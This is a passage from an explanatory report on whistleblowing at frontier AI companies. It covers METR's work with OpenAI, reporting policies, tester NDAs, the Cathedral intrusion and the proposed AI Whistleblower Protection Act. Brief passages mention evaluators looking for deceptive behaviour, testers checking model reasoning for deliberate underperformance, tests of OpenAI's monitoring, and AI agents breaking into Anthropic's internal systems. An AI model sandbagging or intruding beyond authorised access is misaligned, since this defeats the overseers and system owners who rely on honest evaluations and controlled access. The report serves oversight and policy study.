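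Evidence of caution at METR is firmer and predates the dismissals. METR disclosed that during the investigation it was aware its work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents. This affected some of its judgement calls when drafting, editing and discussing redactions. METR stood by its substantive conclusions, so the effect may have been mainly on emphasis and tone. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its criticism even when nobody threatens it.

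The fear that the three described is reasonable, though nobody has shown that it has changed how staff behave. If Korbak's account is accurate, his colleagues know that the person OpenAI chose to speak to METR lost his job over how he did it, but they do not know what he did wrong. Their only sure way to avoid the same mistake is to say less. OpenAI could reduce that risk by telling staff, without naming anyone, what kinds of disclosure broke its rules.

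### Developments since October

As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to have sued OpenAI. A claim based on conversations with METR would be difficult because California's general whistleblower statute covers reports to government agencies and reports inside the company, and METR is not a government agency. Telling a manager about a suspected violation of law could support a claim, but none of the three has publicly described making such a report.

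The three had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it has not done so. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, outsiders who examine its work from inside. METR is to look for harmful or deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access and will see transcripts, monitoring records and versions of the model from different stages. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

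This is considerable access, but less than Altman promised on 12 September, when he said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz agreed that the programme fell short, though he welcomed it and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. It is not known whether the dispute with the three researchers made OpenAI more cautious. The company told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

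OpenAI has also introduced clearer rules about contact with staff. It approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who haven't been approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. She also said that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might have learned what worried the staff.

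Apollo also cannot use what employees say in those discussions in its public reports unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

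These rules improve on the uncertainty that Korbak described, since an approved employee at least knows that the conversation is allowed. They are much less useful to someone who wants to report a problem in confidence. The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC alleged that OpenAI's contracts had once required staff to get permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Apollo's terms have a similar practical effect for employees who are not on the list, but Rule 21F-17 does not forbid those terms, because Apollo is a private organisation.

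The four assessors are also studying how models behave and how well OpenAI can monitor them. None appears to be assigned to check whether someone could steal the weights. An engineer who approached Apollo about a shared password would be raising a matter outside its assignment. Unless OpenAI had approved the engineer in advance, the engineer could also expect the company to learn of the approach before any detailed conversation.

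## The reporting policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tells its staff that they may take a concern to a government authority at any time, without telling the company first. Its written policy covers most security weaknesses, including many that break no law. Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its own safety commitments. It would probably cover a weakness that left model weights exposed, but perhaps not one elsewhere in the company. Neither company appears to give staff a general right to speak to outside evaluators or the press.

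OpenAI first published a reporting policy in 2024, a few months after the dispute over its departure agreements, and revised it in January 2026. Anthropic still had no public policy in November 2025, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies. Anthropic published one soon afterwards, and The Information reported that OpenAI's revision followed similar steps by Anthropic.

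### The two policies compared

The OpenAI column below draws on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and its announcement of that policy. The Anthropic column draws on Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, and the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable.

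| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company | Employees |
| Subjects | Breaches of law or company policy, dangers in the workplace, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, with separate channels for harmful uses of its services and for suggested safety improvements |
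| Anonymous reports | Yes, on any of these subjects | Yes, for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who looks into them | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or security staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to board members if the report concerns that officer |
| Outside recipients | Any government body with authority to receive the report, including Congress | The main channels are internal, though Anthropic told the institute that it also protects external reports |
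| Secrecy terms | Trade secrets stay confidential, except in disclosures that the law protects | Non-disparagement clauses may not stop staff from raising safety concerns |

OpenAI's policy does not list former employees among the people it covers, except in the European Union, where it also extends to job applicants, suppliers and shareholders if the law requires it. Someone who had already resigned, as Kokotajlo had, might therefore have to rely on the law alone.

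The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company its criticisms. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. AIWI was less sure about Anthropic's policy, which it described as partial. It wanted to know how the policy fitted with Anthropic's internal rules on other violations, and on what legal basis Anthropic treats internal reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected. The legal basis matters because a company does not necessarily break the law when it breaks its own safety policy, so an employee who reports a breach may have only the company's promise of protection.

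### Weaknesses that break no law

The Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked companies whether their policies explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy. Engineers who want to report a security weakness often need to know this.

The shared password that opens the store of unreleased weights would almost certainly count as reportable misconduct at OpenAI. The company's definition of misconduct includes breaches of its own policies, and its examples include improper system access and bypassing access controls. Even if the password broke no internal rule, the engineer could still raise it as an AI safety concern. OpenAI's definition of such concerns includes any risk of harm to society from its models, although its examples are mostly about how models behave and how the company releases them, and do not mention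 theft. Someone who stole the weights could cause such a risk by removing a model's safeguards.

At Anthropic, the answer depends more on where the weakness is. The 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to protect the weights of its more capable models against theft, so leaving those weights unsecured could breach the policy even if no law applied. A flaw that exposed salary records probably would not breach it. An employee could report that flaw through another channel, but the company describes only the channel for breaches of the policy as anonymous.

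### What happens to a report

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest. This check matters for security staff because the security team may be asked to investigate a weakness it created or failed to fix.

OpenAI gives AI safety concerns a weaker review. Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people have made the decision with enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI does not regard the process as a formal investigation. If executives had read the engineer's report and decided to leave the password in place for another three months, Compliance could close the case without judging whether that decision was right. The engineer would do better to report the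 problem as a breach of security policy.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The anonymous line is now managed by Compliance, which OpenAI lists separately from Legal. This is an improvement if the two departments are independent in practice.

OpenAI says it cannot see technical data that would identify someone who reports anonymously, but can still exchange messages with that person through its reporting hotline. This anonymity protects someone who reports a widely known problem. But if only three people know about a problem, their managers may guess who reported it.

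OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Twitter and Meta both cited poor performance when they dismissed the security managers who later accused them of retaliation. An OpenAI engineer dismissed for the same stated reason would have to show that the criticism of their work was dishonest.

### Reports to the government and NDAs

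OpenAI lists the SEC, two federal employment agencies, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline as possible recipients of reports, along with any other public body authorised to receive them. Its promise that staff need not notify the company clearly departs from the contracts that whistleblowers described to the SEC in 2024. The promise also covers "concerns" in general, so as written it goes further than laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking. However, a court might not enforce a company policy as it would a statute, and OpenAI can change the policy.

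METR is not a public body, so the clause would not have protected Korbak's conversations with it. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties. It also includes taking documents out of the company's IT system, unless the law protects the person who does so.

When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, because of the technology's importance to national security. It made an exception for protected disclosures. This partly answers Warren and Trahan's question about conflicts between company policy and employment contracts, since a contract should give way when the law protects a report. The exception leaves a gap when a weakness breaks no law. The policy would let the engineer tell an agency about the password, but if no statute protected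 that report, OpenAI might still argue that the technical details were trade secrets.

Anthropic's staff have probably also gained some protection from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule against retaliation. The company listed its shares in November 2026 (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*), so the rule should now apply to its staff, with the same limits that Baig faced.

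### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* listed Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies without a public whistleblowing policy. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). This is a poor reason, since job applicants would also want to know how the company treats people who raise concerns. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that prohibit retaliation, but Meta does not appear to have published a policy specifically for AI staff.

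When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish these policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

Organisations that test OpenAI's models before release also sign NDAs. OpenAI published extracts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

By default, testers see models that OpenAI intends to release. When a test requires more, OpenAI may provide early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, selected results from its own tests, or the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Testers can check that reasoning for signs that the model is deliberately performing badly.

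Under one extract, testers may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, anything those models produce, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extract does not limit its grounds for refusing approval. OpenAI could therefore block an accurate but embarrassing finding, although METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have published work after such reviews.

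Another extract gives researchers more freedom. They may publish results from a publicly released model without approval, and their duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results.

It is unclear whether a tester who noticed the shared password could report it to a regulator. The second extract permits disclosures that a law or court requires, provided that the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings, but no law would normally require the tester to warn a regulator. However, OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", and its contract describes testers as suppliers who perform services. Individual testers may therefore be as free as employees to contact an authority. OpenAI could remove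 the doubt by adding a sentence to the contract.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic said that Cathedral, a security startup, had not fully followed the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme.

Cathedral, founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the agents had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

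*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access that day and found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the accusation about the rules in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company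 Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He said that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have done better.

Anthropic forbids researchers to exploit a flaw further than necessary to prove it exists. They must not keep any data or deliberately read communications, and they must report anything they see by accident. Anthropic also requires a working demonstration and may reject a purely theoretical report. Opening one Slack message might be an accident, but reading a whole discussion would be hard to excuse. Outsiders cannot tell which description fits Cathedral better without Anthropic's access logs.

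Cathedral's draft reached the Washington Post, and a senior Trump administration official said it had circulated within the government. It is unclear whether Anthropic had by then given the written confirmation its rules require. The company had itself told federal officials about the intrusion.

Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute over how serious the findings were. Cathedral sells security services, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Under its rules, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith and whether they keep their protection from legal action. There is no public sign that it has sued Cathedral. An independent coordinator would still be a fairer judge of a researcher who has just embarrassed the company.

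### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A month before the Cathedral dispute became public, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and criticised the company on X. 凤凰网 reported that he called its work a reckless gamble and said that such technology should not be launched from a private company's Slack. His complaint about Anthropic's reliance on ordinary commercial software concerned security, but he was not known as a security engineer, and the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter reported that he also warned of human extinction.

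It is unclear whether confidentiality terms limited what Coxon could tell Congress. His public remarks were opinions and general descriptions, which an NDA would not normally forbid. Anthropic had also promised in 2024 that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns. That promise did not release anyone from a duty to protect trade secrets, so describing a specific unfixed flaw at an open hearing would still have been legally risky.

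### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to restrict what their staff disclose. AI models make it easier for attackers to use the details of an unfixed weakness. 凤凰网 reported that hackers used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI in September 2026.

Researchers outside the companies accept this reasoning. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews reported that developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had publicly identified. The firm had privately disclosed dozens more, many of which still had no fix. It could warn the public that the problem was widespread without telling attackers where the unfixed flaws were.

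Staff may also steal confidential information. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The employee has pleaded not guilty. If staff could share confidential material with anyone they trusted, a thief could claim to be a whistleblower, and spies could target the people who received the material. The Information reported that AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

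Private reports to a named recipient would meet most of these concerns. The engineer can explain that a shared password opens the weight store and still withhold both the password and the weights. Permission to tell one government office does not protect someone who sends the same information to a competitor. OpenAI already allows staff to report to public authorities without notifying the company, so it can't easily argue that such reports are too dangerous in principle.

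The choice of recipient still matters because a report can leak or be stolen. Someone in Congress gave CNN a copy of Zatko's complaint about Twitter, and a government office that collected details of unfixed weaknesses at every AI company would attract hackers. The recipient should accept a short description first and take technical details only through a secure system. It would also need engineers who could judge the report and enough authority to make the company respond. The California Attorney General can enforce the law but may lack those engineers. METR understands AI systems but cannot order a company to fix anything.

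OpenAI and Anthropic could each name an outside evaluator that has already signed an NDA and let any employee tell it about an unfixed weakness in confidence. They could do this without waiting for a new agency. The NDA would still protect the information, and an engineer would have someone to contact if the company ignored a password problem for two months.

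## Research on why staff report or stay silent

Researchers know a fair amount about people who reported wrongdoing but much less about people who saw it and kept quiet. Well-known whistleblowers often feared punishment or the disapproval of people around them, and many doubted that anyone would act on their report. Fewer seem to have feared a lawsuit or prosecution. Surveys of AI staff suggest similar fears, but the survey numbers are hard to rely on. Hardly any of the evidence is about security engineers.

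### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) drew the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project in Washington. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, before any of the AI disputes described earlier. They come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, and nearly three quarters took place in the United States.

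Each case took one and a half to three hours to research, mostly from interviews and press reports. Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the report and the motives behind it. They marked a field as unclear when the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges.

At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case. Comparing accounts reduces this bias but cannot remove it, because their preferred source was an interview with the whistleblower.

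Half of the 30 people first reported the problem inside their organisation, and half went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had reported to an outsider. Baig also reported internally at WhatsApp before going outside, and an earlier study of British whistleblowers by Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same shift from internal to external reporting.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers studied suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment and unjust dismissal, and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half, but at least 17 per cent benefited. One who benefited was Erin Brockovich, who had never worked for the energy company she exposed.

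Beri and Baker also recorded what might have discouraged each person from reporting.

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

### The people missing from the sample

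Everyone in the table's 30 cases spoke up, and at least 43 per cent of them feared retaliation. This does not show that fear keeps people quiet, because the table leaves out colleagues who stayed silent. Fear would explain a great deal about who reported if, say, 90 per cent of those colleagues were afraid, but it would explain nothing if the share was the same in both groups.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful reports. They gathered some information about colleagues who stayed silent, but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish separately. This makes the low count for legal consequences especially easy to misread. Legal threats may have had little effect on the people in the sample, or they may have frightened others into staying silent, which would have kept them out of it.

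The sample is also skewed toward famous cases. A dismissal is more newsworthy than a complaint that a manager quietly resolved, so the true rate of retaliation is probably lower than in this sample. Employees also hear mostly about the famous cases, which may make them more afraid than the average risk justifies.

AIWI has collected more recent cases from AI and large technology companies, choosing 22 from more than 70. The six named whistleblowers all tried internal channels first, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. The other 16 cases reached the public between March 2025 and February 2026 through journalists who did not name their sources. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 sought anonymity. The difference probably comes more from how the two groups chose their cases than from any special caution among AI staff, since lists of notable whistleblowers favour people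 with known names.

### Recommendations for an AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about breaches of AI rules. The first two are that the office should pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps a larger share than the SEC pays, and that penalties should be large enough to make breaking the law unprofitable.

The 30 cases provide little direct support for rewards, because only four people used a procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely mainly on economic theory and experiments, and they acknowledge that the experiments conflict on whether payment weakens moral motives. The engineer with the shared password would also get no reward if the company had broken no law, because there would be no penalty to share.

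Recommended protections for whistleblowers include a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face violence, anonymous reporting, and strong cybersecurity at the office that receives the reports. Another recommendation is that the office have enough staff to sort through them. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people.

The remaining recommendations are to publicise the office, build trust in it, and advise people who are unsure whether they have a case. AIWI already offers a form of this advice. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with AIWI co-founder Karl Koch, describes Third Opinion, an anonymous service that connects insiders with independent experts. An engineer could use it to find out whether a weakness is serious before deciding whether to report it.

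### Surveys of AI staff

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82 per cent of the AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity.

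The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated product claim would count the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous flaw. "AI workers" is a broad group, and readers can conclude little about frontier developers without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and how many worked at such a company. The result also concerns silence in meetings, and someone who says nothing there may still write to a manager afterwards.

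Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, described an anonymous survey by OAISIS, now called AIWI. They wrote that AI employees either did not know where to report concerns or feared retaliation for reporting them. They gave no sample size or percentages because OAISIS had not yet published its full results, but they quoted three replies. One person believed that going to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements" they had signed. Another thought an anonymous tip to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

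The third expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI companies* presents the same sentence as evidence from interviews with insiders, so the two documents are not independent. The post also quotes an employee who knew little about their company's procedures and found it uncomfortable to ask. A company could easily solve that problem by explaining the procedures to everyone, so that nobody has to reveal an interest in them by asking.

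AIWI has since designed a better survey with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what they know about reporting channels and what stops them from speaking up. To exclude impostors, AIWI recruits through controlled entry points and asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer. No results appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

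Unlike the case studies, the survey could reach people who have never reported anything. But people with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and AIWI has an interest in the result because it campaigns for stronger protection. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" on its website, but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This monitoring may only be a harmless check for fake answers, but security engineers are especially likely to notice the contradiction.

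### The Gladstone interviews

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. Only some worked at AI companies, and the others included former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lawyers and data centre executives.

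In a published report, one former researcher said that AI companies were "trying to crack down" on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. The report does not name the researcher or any company that did this, and it does not describe a specific punishment. The statement is evidence that at least one insider believed companies were cracking down, but it does not show how common this was.

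A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses in more detail. One could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers undetected. Testers had found the second weakness and recorded it in internal documents and on Slack. The researcher said that security teams and managers knew about both problems but did not address them for months, and he did not know whether OpenAI had fixed them.

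This resembles the shared-password case, except that several people had apparently spoken up and the company still did not act. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo quoted OpenAI's reply that the claims "appear outdated" and did not reflect its current security. The reply does not contradict the researcher, who was describing the past.

Anonymity probably made these interviews possible, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. The account of the two weaknesses is similar to William Saunders's Senate testimony, and readers cannot tell whether it comes from an independent witness. The published report also redacts technical details. The Harrises advise the government on this subject and argue for much stronger security, which gives them a reason to emphasise alarming accounts. They did include a dissenting view in a footnote, from another former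 researcher who guessed that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger of Chinese spying and did not care, because nobody would dismiss them for bad security.

These interviews share the weakness of the 30 cases, since the people who agreed to speak to government advisers were by definition not silent.

### Separating the restraints

The clearest recent evidence on legal threats comes from Google DeepMind. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report on a non-disparagement clause that many staff at its London laboratory signed as a condition of employment. One employee said that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some openly criticised it. They were evidently less afraid of speaking to colleagues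 than to the public, as one would expect if the contract was the main restraint. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new staff.

Financial pressure is hard to separate from other reasons for staying silent. OpenAI's old departure agreements combined a legal promise with a threat to equity, so a person who signed might have feared breaking the promise or losing the equity. Staff may also worry that bad news will lower the value of everyone's shares. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that people are more likely to be dishonest as a group when they share a reward, and applies this to increases in an AI company's value. If that is right, a promise not to cancel anyone's equity would remove only part of the financial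 pressure.

A damaged career can hurt an employee more than lost equity, and an employer can cause that damage without suing. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone still at the company sees that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove and takes this as a warning. This is plausible, but they do not measure how her colleagues reacted.

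There is little direct evidence about loyalty. The most common deterrent Beri and Baker found was loss of social standing, meaning that people expected others to think less of them. That fear is separate from loyalty, which could lead someone to stay silent to protect a friend even if they didn't care about their own reputation. Only two of the 30 seem to have worried about harming the organisation. Beri and Baker suspect that the social consequences are worse in AI because the industry is small and close-knit. An engineer who reports a shared password may be exposing a close colleague's mistake.

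The evidence is weakest for fear of helping attackers or rivals, which Beri and Baker did not record as a separate deterrent. Some of the Harrises' sources asked them to withhold the details of cheap attacks on data centres. These sources still described the attacks to the Harrises, so their caution affected what they wanted published more than whether they spoke. Security engineers may well behave the same way, since coordinated vulnerability disclosure also involves reporting a flaw privately before publishing its details.

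There is better evidence that people expect reporting to change nothing. At least 12 of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's study had this doubt, and the former OpenAI researcher's account shows how it could arise. Protection from dismissal helps an employee who is afraid, but one who expects to be ignored needs to see that earlier reports led to fixes.

### Security staff

Beri and Baker do not say how many of their 30 whistleblowers worked in computer security. The Washington Times (2024), in its coverage of earlier Gladstone interviews, mentioned a security official who reportedly told an AI worker that their laboratory was not concerned about China. An insider passed this on to Edouard Harris, who told the newspaper, so the account is third-hand. If the account is accurate, the official saw no problem to report, and whistleblower protection would have made no difference. The cases of Zatko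 and Baig are much better documented, but both chose to report.

Security staff may have more reason than researchers to fear identification, because security teams help to find leakers. AIWI describes press reports that OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to staff emails and Slack messages, then used it to compare them with leaked news articles and identify who had seen the information. A security engineer at OpenAI would probably know better than most colleagues how hard it is to stay anonymous.

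### How to measure silence

A direct study would start with everyone who knew about a weakness, whether or not they reported it. Several AI companies could give a university their records of serious weaknesses that were not fixed by an internal deadline. The researchers would contact everyone who had seen each record and ask whom they had told, what happened next and why they had not told anyone else. They could calculate what share of informed staff stayed silent and compare security engineers with other employees. The companies should never see individual answers.

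Some people would still be afraid to answer honestly, and a list experiment can help. Half of the respondents receive four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four statements plus a fifth, such as "I have kept quiet about a serious security weakness because I feared punishment". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent of respondents have probably kept quiet for that reason, though no individual has admitted it. With a typical spread of answers, estimating the share to within ten percentage points would take about 800 people in each group, so the researchers would probably have to survey security staff from several companies.

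The researchers could also show each person a short story about the shared password, with details varied at random, and ask whether they would report the problem. In some versions, an engineer who reports it could be sued or lose equity. In others, a friend caused the problem, the report has to include details useful to a thief, or managers ignored an earlier warning. Comparing the answers would show which details make people less willing to report. People do not always do what they say they would, so the researchers should check the answers against what staff did about the real weaknesses in the records.

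## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would forbid employers to punish staff for telling a manager, a government agency or a member of Congress about a lapse that could let someone steal a leading AI model. For example, it would protect an engineer who reported a shared password, even if sharing it broke no law. It would not protect reports to the press or to outside evaluators such as METR.

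Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Chuck Grassley, introduced the bill in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. As of 9 December 2026, it was unclear whether they had succeeded.

### Security vulnerabilities and AI violations

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" a person, including a foreign entity, to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". Technology counts as emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy is at least comparable to the state of the art at the time.

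Under this definition, a lapse can qualify even if it breaks no law and nobody has exploited it. The employee does not have to prove that a theft is likely or that the thief would do harm with the model.

The main limit is that the technology must be state of the art. Unreleased weights at OpenAI or Anthropic would easily qualify, but a model from two years ago might not, and the bill doesn't specify who decides. A thief must also be able to acquire an AI system, and knowledge of how to build one may not count. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023 copied design details but apparently no model. An employee who had warned that those systems were badly protected might have fallen outside the definition, even though the details could have been valuable to a rival.

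An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An employee can therefore report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it is serious and the company has handled it badly.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe first. The threshold is also much lower than California's test for frontier AI staff. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who reveals that a model causes emotional attachment in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. That would be a danger to public health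 under the federal bill, but probably not a catastrophic risk under California's law.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but propose amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from AIWI. They want Congress to delete the requirement that the company responded inadequately to the danger, which they say is new to federal whistleblower law. The employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. Their criticism is convincing, since an employee often cannot see everything the company has done about a problem. The definition of an AI security vulnerability does not contain this requirement.

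### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to any employer engaged in commerce, so staff of private AI companies would have the same protection as staff of listed ones. They could give information to:

- a supervisor;
- anyone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can investigate the problem or do something about it;
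- the Attorney General or the "appropriate regulatory official";
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress.

The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. They do not have to report internally before they go to the government.

Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board would have fitted the bill's terms well, since he warned that foreign actors could steal model weights. The official warning he says he received for sending it might then have been illegal. OpenAI could have argued that outside directors oversee a company and do not work for it, but a court would probably have been reluctant to exclude the people with the most authority to act. The bill would not have protected him for sending a document to three outside researchers.

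Korbak's conversations with METR would not have been covered either, because outside evaluators are not on the list. An evaluator's staff may also lack protection when they report something themselves because, as Gitau and colleagues explain, they have a contract with their own organisation and usually none with the AI company. If a METR researcher told an agency about an exposed store of model weights at OpenAI, the bill would not stop OpenAI from having the researcher removed from the project. An individual tester whom OpenAI paid directly might count as a contractor. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

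They would also protect disclosure to the public when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This makes sense for many safety concerns, but for an unfixed security weakness, the protection would need to require that the person withhold details useful to an attacker.

### From complaint to remedy

An employee who suffered retaliation would follow the same basic route that Baig took after WhatsApp dismissed him.

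1. The employee files a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill borrows its procedure from the law that protects airline whistleblowers, which sets a deadline of 90 days after the retaliation.
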